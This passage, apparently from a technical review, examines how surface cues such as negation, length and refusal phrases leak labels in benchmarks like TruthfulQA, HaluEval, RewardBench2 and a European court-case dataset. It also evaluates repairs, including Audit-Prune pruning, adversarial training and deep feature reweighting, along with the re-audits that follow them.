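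Most of the signal behind this result came from negation. The word "no" occurs in 195 correct and 49 incorrect answers, "not" in 96 and 38, and "nothing" in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Length had little to do with it. Correct answers average 9.4 words and incorrect ones 8.6, so the developers had largely succeeded in matching their lengths.

A single-word audit would have found these three words. If no answer contained more than one of them, a depth-three tree that checked for each in turn would label about 67% of the answers correctly, nearly the accuracy of the six features. A word audit would therefore probably have caught the main cue in the replacement version, though it would have missed the tricks in the original.

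Namjoo and colleagues warn against reading too much into the negation result. If many people wrongly believe that something happens, the true answer is often that nothing happens. Negation is then part of what makes the answer correct, and an expert following the protocol described earlier would mark it "depends on context". The researchers still object to how much the form of an answer reveals about its correctness if people use the benchmark as a general test of truthfulness. Their objection seems right, because a system that denies everything would do well on myths without any information about them, but badly on surprising claims that are true.

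They also compare their 68.9% with 66.9%, the top score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026. This is weak evidence about the benchmark's difficulty, because the leading model had only 8 billion parameters, and the developers had already found that the strongest model in their own comparison was probably close to human performance. The tasks also differ, because the regression labels individual answers without using the question.

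Namjoo and colleagues also cite a higher figure from Nikhil Chandak and others, who fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on TruthfulQA's answer options alone and reached 83%. This result is harder to interpret than a similar one in natural language inference, where the task should be impossible without the premise. A model may well have learned that watermelon seeds pass through the digestive system, and can then classify that statement as true without the question. Some of the 83% could therefore reflect the knowledge that TruthfulQA is supposed to test. The six-feature result doesn't have this ambiguity, because the features contain no facts about the world.

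### Whether the cues inflate TruthfulQA scores

To find out whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA learn these cues, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers with the cues reversed. The true answers were short, plain assertions, while the false ones were longer, began with a negation and included a hedge. They then trained nine classifiers on the full set of TruthfulQA answers, using internal representations from existing language models. Five of the nine scored below 50% on the reversed pairs, with a low of 26.7%. On another 131 pairs, written without instructions to favour or avoid any cue, all nine scored between 53% and 68%.

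These results suggest that several classifiers had learned to associate negation or length with truth. However, reversing the cues produced some odd sentences, such as a false answer that begins, "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A second language model judged that 40 of 111 restyled false answers no longer made the same claim as the plain version. People checked that every answer was true or false as intended, but the style may still have confused the classifiers.

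The experiment is also weak evidence about the scores that companies and researchers usually report, because they often test language models on TruthfulQA without first training them on its answers. These models have less opportunity to learn the benchmark's patterns. A more relevant test is whether weakening the cues changes how models rank. Namjoo and colleagues compared the accuracy of 14 models on the full benchmark and on a subset of 476 questions chosen to weaken the cues. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, but 8% of them fell below 0.915, so chance could explain the difference.

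The comparison thus shows no clear sign that the cues distorted the ranking. However, it can't detect a bias that raised every model's score by a similar amount, and the largest model had only about 14 billion parameters. To test whether a particular model relies on the cues, one would need to edit the answers without changing their truth and see whether its choices changed.

### The same features in other benchmarks

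Namjoo and colleagues applied the six features to 13 other benchmarks. The table shows some of the results. The classifier was given only the hypothesis for the inference datasets and only the question for BoolQ.

| Benchmark | What a system must decide | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Whether an answer is hallucinated, or made up | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Whether a medical answer is hallucinated | 0.821 |
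| TruthfulQA, binary version | Which answer is true | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise | 0.591 |
| FEVER | Whether evidence supports a claim | 0.578 |
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question is yes or no | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Which solution to an everyday physical problem works | 0.509 |

They used AUC because accuracy can mislead when the labels are unbalanced. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options each, their classifier labeled 75% of the options correctly. But three out of four options are wrong, so calling every option wrong gives the same accuracy. The classifier's AUC was only 0.542.

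HaluEval QA has by far the strongest leakage, mainly because its hallucinated answers, which a language model wrote, are longer than the correct ones (an average of 11.2 words versus 2.3). Without the features for length and word regularity, the classifier's AUC falls to 0.544. Its success with those features is strong evidence that a system can solve the task without the intended reasoning, since it never saw the question or the reference text needed to check an answer. Benchmarks that reuse the data also have this problem. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the features reach an AUC of 0.971 on that portion.

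HaluEval QA also shows that a shortcut can solve a benchmark without inflating every model's score. GPT-3.5 got 62.6% on it, while a rule that labels every answer over 27 characters as hallucinated gets 93.3%, so GPT-3.5 evidently made little use of length. A model trained on HaluEval's labels would be far more likely to learn the rule, and its score would then barely measure hallucination detection.

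In MedHallu, word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, and the other features raise it considerably. On PIQA, the features perform close to chance, and the weak signal in BoolQ disappears without the length and regularity features.

### Refusals in RewardBench2

RewardBench2 tests reward models, which score a language model's responses and are often used to train it. A good reward model should score the preferred response higher than the rejected ones. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery and statistical stages of their pipeline on six parts of the benchmark.

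In the safety part, refusals and apologies strongly predicted the preferred response. When a prompt involved personal information, responses containing a refusal phrase were always preferred (odds ratio 161). Responses containing apologetic words were preferred 89% of the time (odds ratio 25.5).

A refusal is often the right response to a request for someone's private details, so these phrases resemble negation in TruthfulQA. They would be a shortcut if a reward model favoured refusals whatever the request. One could test for this by adding harmless requests that look dangerous, for which the helpful response is better. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns, so their results do not show whether the patterns raise any model's score.

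Some of their other findings are easier to call spurious. In the mathematics part, a phrase offering to help solve the problem step by step had an odds ratio of 22.7 for the preferred response, although it doesn't indicate whether the solution is correct. In the factual accuracy part, section headings had an odds ratio of 2.8. Both features are good candidates for a model test because an auditor can delete them without changing the mathematics or the facts.

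### Flagged words in CKBP v2

Fang and colleagues flagged 83 of 3,852 words in CKBP v2, a benchmark of about 5,000 commonsense statements. They concluded that these words do not significantly affect the benchmark's quality because none is very frequent.

The flagged words' low frequency is a weak reason to dismiss their links to plausibility. Because the significance threshold is strict, chance probably explains few, if any, of the 83 links. Each flagged word occurs at least 20 times, so together they account for at least 1,660 occurrences, and a classifier could use different words in different statements. Training a tree or a linear model on the flagged words alone would show how well they predict plausibility together, but Fang and colleagues did not report such a test.

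A better reason to think the words do little harm is that the specialised models Fang and colleagues evaluated were trained on other commonsense databases, with randomly drawn statements as negative examples. A word's link to "implausible" in CKBP v2 helps such a model only if the training data contains the same link. The benchmark also remains hard despite these words. The best model in the comparison had an AUC of 74, while guessing gives 50 and people reached 94.

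### Why a clean audit does not prove validity

A word-based classifier by Gururangan and colleagues got 67% of SNLI labels right from the hypotheses alone, although SNLI's AUC in the six-feature audit was only 0.591. The six features measure negation, hedging and length, so they cannot detect words such as "sleeping" or "outdoors". Namjoo and colleagues say that a low AUC shows only that there is little leakage of the kind their features can measure.

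A word audit misses some cues, such as those that depend on comparing two texts. Ravuru and Srivastava had a similar difficulty when they tested 95 candidate patterns on the part of RewardBench2 that checks whether responses follow precise instructions. None of the patterns had a significant link to the preferred response, which they note could mean either that there are no surface cues or that their patterns can't express them.

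Wrong labels can make an audit look cleaner, because random errors weaken the link between a word and a label. Suppose a word occurs with one of two equally common labels 80% of the time. If 10% of all labels are reversed at random, that share falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. With enough random errors, no word would predict the label, but the benchmark would be worthless. The fault in the court data showed up through the word "represented" only because the questionable labels were concentrated in cases with a standard opening.

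Even with accurate labels and no shortcuts, a benchmark can contain the wrong questions, or models may have memorised its answers from public copies. Arguing that a benchmark is valid requires positive evidence that its inputs allow the intended reasoning and that success depends on that reasoning.

In *Pretrained Language Models v. Court Ruling Predictions*, Vaudaux, Bazzoli and colleagues (2023) studied 987 French appeal rulings on whether the children of separated parents should live with their mother, their father or both in turn. French rulings often reveal the outcome in several places, so legal specialists labelled every segment of every ruling as facts, reasons, the earlier judgment, the decision or none of these. This let the researchers hide the decision from a classifier.

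Given only the facts and the judges' reasons, the best classifier, which used single words, got 57% right, compared with 50% for always answering "mother". The test set has about 200 rulings, so the standard error is around 3.5 points and the 7-point advantage is small. Three French language models scored between 48% and 52%. The same models scored between 92% and 96% when given the decision and the earlier judgment, so they could extract an outcome when the text contained it.

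Vaudaux and colleagues also gave the facts and reasons from 100 rulings to law experts and laypeople, who predicted the outcome with 89% to 96% accuracy. The texts therefore contain enough information for a careful reader to predict the ruling, while single words are of little use. Together, these findings support the benchmark's validity more strongly than a short list of flagged words would. The classifiers had only about 670 rulings to learn from, though, and might have found more cues with more data. The judges' reasons may also point clearly towards the decision, in which case the task measures how well a system follows an argument more than how well it forecasts a ruling.

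T.Y.S.S and colleagues have no comparable human score for task J. Their expert already knew many of the cases, so they did not ask her to predict the outcomes.

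## Repairing the dataset or retraining the model

Once an audit confirms a spurious cue, one can change the dataset, change how models learn from it, or do both. The data need repair if the labels are wrong or the source text contains material that does not belong in the task. Retraining cannot correct a dataset that labels inadmissible cases as non-violations. Retraining makes more sense when the cue is spread through text that the task needs. For example, hiding the respondent state would require deleting its cities, courts and statutes as well as its name, and many cases would no longer make sense.

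Retraining leaves the test set as it was, however, so the next model that uses the shortcut will still get a good score.

### Deleting text and splitting classes

The simplest data repair is to delete the text that carries the cue. T.Y.S.S and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers, and macro-F1 rose by 1.4 points in task J and fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points in the other three tasks. The deletion has to cover both the training and the test texts, because a model trained with the numbers does badly without them.

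One could delete the opening sentence of the inadmissible cases in the same way, but those cases would still be shorter than the others. Both cues exist because the "non-violation" class mixes two kinds of case. T.Y.S.S and colleagues therefore recommend finer labels, such as ones that separate inadmissible cases from those the court dismissed on the merits.

Splitting the class also makes the scores more informative. With two classes, the imaginary classifier that recognises every wholly inadmissible case and predicts "violation" for everything else had a macro-F1 of 83.6 on the test set of task J. With three classes, and without the 11 test cases that fit none of them, its F1 would be 100 for inadmissible cases, 91 for violations and zero for genuine non-violations. Its macro-F1 would be 64, and readers could see from the zero that it can't do what the task is meant to test.

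Namazov and colleagues left the inadmissible cases out of their new dataset, which solves the same problem but left them with only 1,573 non-violation cases. To get a balanced subset, they had to set aside about 90% of the violation cases. They chose the remaining violation cases to preserve the mix of articles and dates. Matching the two classes on text length as well would remove another cue.

Changing a dataset that is already in wide use would make new scores incomparable with old ones, so researchers can instead keep the data and publish the scores of simple baselines beside those of their models. A particularly useful baseline would be a shallow tree limited to the words an expert has rejected. If that tree scored 70 and a new model scored 72, the model's score would be weak evidence of legal reasoning.

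### Pruning with Audit-Prune

Another option is to remove the examples that contribute most to a cue. Namjoo and colleagues developed a program called Audit-Prune for benchmarks that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. They applied it to the binary version of TruthfulQA, using the six surface features from their audit, such as negation count and word count.

Audit-Prune first trains the audit's logistic regression, which gives each feature *f* a weight β*_f*. For each pair *i*, it then calculates Δ*_i,f*, the value of the feature in the correct answer minus its value in the incorrect one, measured in standard deviations. It also calculates the average gap over all pairs. The score of a pair is

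*b_i* = Σ |β*_f*| × |Δ*_i,f*|,

where the sum includes only the features for which the pair's gap has the same sign as the average gap. A high score means that the pair strongly reinforces the pattern the regression uses.

For example, suppose the weight is 0.8 for negations and 0.1 for word count, and that correct answers have more of both on average. In one pair, the correct answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negations and 0.5 higher on word count, so its score is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.25. In another pair, the word count difference is the same but the incorrect answer has more negations, so only word count contributes and the score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Audit-Prune would remove the first pair long before the second, which weakens the pattern.

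The program runs as follows:

1. Score all the remaining pairs and remove the one with the highest score.
2. Recalculate the standard deviations, weights and gaps, and measure the regression's AUC on pairs it was not trained on.
3. Repeat until the AUC is no higher than a chosen threshold.
4. Go through the removed pairs and put back any whose return keeps the AUC within the threshold. Stop when a full pass adds nothing.

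The recalculation is necessary because removing pairs changes which features matter. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. The add-back step recovers pairs that the program didn't need to remove. With a threshold of 0.53, this step returned 89 pairs to TruthfulQA.

The final set has 476 of the original 790 pairs. The AUC of the six features fell from 0.715 to 0.528, with a 95% interval of 0.503 to 0.557, so a very weak signal remains. Model rankings stayed largely the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.915.

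Namjoo and colleagues also tried AFLite, an older method that removes the examples that are easiest to predict from a neural model's internal representation. At the same size of 476 pairs, the AUC after AFLite was 0.603. Audit-Prune has an advantage in this comparison because it directly targets the features that the AUC measures. AFLite might do better at removing cues that the six features don't capture.

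### What pruning costs and misses

A smaller benchmark gives less precise scores. For a model that gets 60% of the pairs right, the standard error rises from 1.7 points with 790 pairs to 2.2 with 476.

Pruning also changes the benchmark's mix of topics. Audit-Prune kept 39 of the 46 questions in three categories about confusing one person, place or thing with another. It kept only 22 of the 69 questions on superstitions, myths and the paranormal, and one of the ten on politics. Many questions about superstitions have negative true answers, and Audit-Prune can't separate negations that are part of the truth from those that come from the writers' habits. The full set, or new questions whose true answers are surprising but positive, would be a better test of whether a model repeats superstitions.

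The AUC of 0.528 is also probably too low, because the program used the same measure to decide which pairs to keep. Like the original audit, it does not measure topic words, grammatical patterns, or cues that appear only when the answer is read together with the question.

The test with reversed cues, described earlier, is more convincing. Eight of the nine classifiers were more accurate on it when trained on the pruned set instead of the full one, and five of the increases were statistically significant. One classifier's accuracy rose from 43% to 63%. Training on random subsets of 476 pairs brought no comparable improvement, so the smaller size of the pruned set doesn't explain the gains. On the 131 ordinary pairs, accuracy didn't change significantly for any of the nine.

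Two of the nine classifiers still scored below 50% on the reversed pairs after pruning. The six-feature regression got every reversed pair wrong, whether it was trained on the full or the pruned set. Pruning had weakened the link between the cues and the correct answers without changing its direction.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

T.Y.S.S and colleagues changed the training instead. They used adversarial training, in which one part of a model tries to detect the cue and another part learns to hide it. Their model has three kinds of components:

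- A feature extractor, *F*, turns the text *x* into a list of numbers, called a representation.
- A classifier, *C*, predicts the label *y* from the representation.
- A discriminator, *D_k*, tries to predict a distracting attribute *y_k* from the same representation.

One discriminator predicted the respondent state, another predicted which length range the text fell into, and the third predicted which words on the expert's list the text contained.

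Each discriminator learns to minimise its own error, or loss:

*L*(*D_k*(*F*(*x*)), *y_k*).

The feature extractor and the classifier learn to minimise

*L*(*C*(*F*(*x*)), *y*) − Σ*_k* λ*_k* *L*(*D_k*(*F*(*x*)), *y_k*).

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second has a minus sign, so the feature extractor's loss falls when the discriminators do badly. The settings λ*_k* determine how much the second term counts. If the training works, the representation contains enough information to predict the label but not enough to tell whether "represented" was in the text.

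A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminators allows all the components to be trained together. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the gradients from the discriminators by −λ. Each discriminator therefore learns to find the cue, while the reversed gradients train the feature extractor to make the cue harder to find.

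Suppose raising one weight in the feature extractor reduces the prediction loss at a rate of 0.2 but also reduces the discriminator's loss at a rate of 0.5, because it makes the cue easier to detect. With λ = 0.1, the net benefit of raising the weight is 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the algorithm still raises it, but by less. With λ = 1, the net benefit is −0.3, so the algorithm lowers the weight.

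A high λ can lower accuracy if the word is correlated with the label in the dataset. In the training set for task J, 20% of the cases with "represented" are violations, compared with 72% of the cases without it. If the representation hid the word completely, the classifier would have to predict "violation" equally often in both groups, and could get at most 78% of the training cases right. Accuracy falls because hiding the word also hides much of the information about admissibility. This is a reason to repair the labels first and use adversarial training for the cues that remain.

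A failed discriminator doesn't prove that the information is gone, either. A stronger one, trained afterwards on the finished representation, might still find it.

### Results on the court cases

T.Y.S.S and colleagues repeated the comparison with expert rationales to test whether the retrained models gave more weight to relevant text. The table shows the percentage of each model's highest-scoring paragraphs that an expert had also marked.

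| Model | Task J | Task B | Task A | Task A given B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 28.22 | 36.65 | 36.65 | 36.65 |
| Baseline | 29.73 | 39.07 | 40.10 | 41.36 |
| Paragraph numbers deleted | 31.53 | 41.47 | 41.93 | 41.86 |
| Numbers deleted, vocabulary discriminator | 33.77 | 43.34 | 44.48 | 44.39 |
| Numbers deleted, all three discriminators | 34.48 | 44.84 | 45.95 | 44.91 |
| *p*-value, last model against numbers deleted | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.071 |

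Agreement rose at each step in every task. But in task J, deleting the paragraph numbers accounted for more than a third of the total increase. That increase, from 29.73 to 34.48, was also modest: if an expert had marked 20 paragraphs in a case, it would mean about one more correct paragraph.

The samples are small, and the standard errors of the scores are around 3 points. For task J, the paper gives the number of marked test cases as 50 in one place and 25 in another. The *p*-values come from paired tests. These compare two models on the same cases, so they can detect smaller differences than the standard errors suggest. Both models in each comparison lack paragraph numbers, so the tests measure only the effect of the discriminators. A fifth comparison, on the development set of task J, gave a *p*-value of 0.164. After a Bonferroni correction for five tests, only the result for task A would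 remain significant.

In task J, the same lawyer supplied the word list and the marked paragraphs, which could have helped the retrained models. But agreement also rose in the other three tasks, where other researchers marked the paragraphs, so the improvement probably doesn't just reflect one person's judgment.

The lawyer also rated 40 cases from task A given B on two scales from −2 to 2, using displays that highlighted the words each model had relied on. With all three discriminators, the average rating for whether the highlighted words were enough to support the prediction rose from 0.15 to 0.55, and the average for avoiding irrelevant words rose from 0.48 to 0.63. The highlights were also less scattered, and more of them formed continuous passages.

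Prediction scores hardly changed. The model with all three discriminators scored 0.3 points of macro-F1 higher than the baseline in task J and 1.0 higher in task A given B, but 1.7 lower in task B and 0.7 lower in task A. T.Y.S.S and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between training runs, so some of the differences may be noise. They also don't report repeating the test of inserting "represented" into violation cases, which would have tested more directly whether the retrained models ignored the word.

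They conclude that the method works in principle but "the improvement is small", since agreement stayed below 50% in every task. They suspect the models had partly shifted to other spurious attributes that the audit did not reveal.

### Comparing word lists by their effect on retraining

One way to compare methods for discovering cues is to retrain a model with each method's list. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and harmless comments they had used to test their statistical checks. They divided the comments into 16 groups, one for toxic and one for harmless comments about each of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any of these groups.

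The retraining used deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the model's final layer. For each cue, the retraining data contained equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without it, so that the cue no longer predicted the label. The BERT results are averages over three runs.

| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 58.97% | 1.32 |
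| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.80% | 6.91 |
| Patterns from a language model, without statistical checks | 65.10% | 4.21 |
| PMI words that passed the statistical checks | 68.19% | 0.85 |
| UNMASK patterns | 71.84% | 1.94 |

The UNMASK result is slightly above the 70.1% from an earlier study that used hand-labelled identity groups. Average accuracy over all comments fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

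The advantage of 3.65 points over the checked PMI words may not come entirely from better discovery. The worst-group accuracy of 71.84% is for nine patterns that had also passed a strict edit test, which removed only one pattern at a time. With all ten patterns, it was 70.67%. The word lists are clearer evidence of better discovery. The top ten PMI words were all insults, which are a legitimate sign of toxicity, while the UNMASK patterns included words for six of the eight identities.

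Surprisingly, balancing the data on insults helped. One likely reason is that the balanced groups contain as many toxic comments as harmless ones. The original model did worst on toxic comments that mentioned Christians, so giving toxic comments more weight would improve results for that group regardless of which cue was balanced. A control that balanced only the labels would show how much of the improvement comes from the added weight.

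The ranking reversed when Ravuru and Srivastava used another method, product of experts, which first trains a small model on only the listed cues. The main model then learns less from examples that the small model predicts confidently. The PMI words reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.34%, compared with 65.96% for the UNMASK patterns.

Compared with the simpler lists, the UNMASK patterns made the model more accurate on all eight groups of harmless comments, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic comments, by up to 5.9 points. Averaged over the 16 groups, the methods differed by less than 0.6 points. A moderator who wants to avoid deleting harmless comments about minorities might therefore prefer the UNMASK patterns, and one who wants to catch abuse might prefer the PMI words. Worst-group accuracy after retraining depends on the retraining method as well as the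 list, so it can't show which way of finding cues is best.

Retraining a model to rely less on legitimate words may do little harm when a text expresses the same thing in many ways. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to rely less on words such as "superb" and "stupid" in film reviews, and in a single run its accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 91.9%. But a short text, or a legal case that depends on one fact, may have no other words that convey the same information.

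### Auditing again after a repair

After a repair that changes the data, the auditor can audit the dataset again by training a new series of trees, since removing the strongest cue may reveal others. If only the model has changed, new trees would split on the same words as before, so the auditor has to test the model itself.

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their edit test on BERT models that they had retrained for natural language inference, and found that the models still relied on the cues. After retraining with three variants of DFR, removing a cue changed the predictions by about 40% as much as it had before. With product of experts, about half of the original effect remained, and the results varied widely between runs.

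A repair can also make some predictions worse. Suppose a model adds up three contributions to the log-odds that the court found a violation. In one violation case, the relevant facts contribute +1, the word "represented" contributes −1.5, and the length of the text contributes +1. The total is +0.5, so the model correctly predicts "violation", but only because the length shortcut offsets most of the effect of "represented". If retraining removes only the effect of length, the total becomes −0.5 and the prediction is wrong.

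Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analysed this effect mathematically in a simplified linear model, where neutralising more cues never lowers the accuracy of the worst group but can lower that of other groups. Experiments showed the same pattern with bird photographs in which both the background and a watermark were linked to the type of bird. Training on photographs with randomly replaced backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

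An auditor should report results for every combination of known cues, because an average could hide a group on which the repair made the classifier worse. In task J, this would mean separate scores for long and short violation cases, each with and without "represented", and the same for non-violation cases.

Training on edited examples, as in the bird experiments, also requires accurate edits. When 5% of the edited photographs showed the wrong kind of bird but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy with randomised backgrounds fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Edited text can easily contain that many errors. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits by hand and found that 6 had the wrong label.

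The re-audit should measure changes in log-odds as well as how often the predicted label changes. Alavi trained image classifiers on data with eight cues. Changing one cue rarely changed the predicted label, because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed labels found no cues in three of five runs, while a test based on log-odds found all eight.

Alavi proposes repeating the cycle of testing and retraining until no candidate edit changes the log-odds more than an irrelevant edit does. The irrelevant edit has to be of the same kind as the candidate. When the comparison used only minor changes to the image, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. It flagged none when the comparison used edits of that kind. For a court case, a suitable comparison would be deleting a neutral sentence of the same length as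 the one that contains the cue.

Even this stopping rule covers only the cues that someone has thought to edit. Nearly all of Alavi's experiments used images, and in the one on natural language inference, selecting edits brought no benefit over using them all. Training on all 12 kinds of rewritten text scored 64.7% on HANS, a set designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. Selecting edits based on the model's mistakes scored 62.8%, and training without edits scored 59.0%.

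A re-audit should also use some features that the repair did not. For the pruned version of TruthfulQA, an auditor could train shallow trees on the words of the 952 remaining answers, since Audit-Prune used no individual words other than negations and hedges. For the retrained court models, a second lawyer could review words from later rounds of the trees, and the auditor could then insert the words that lawyer rejects into real cases.
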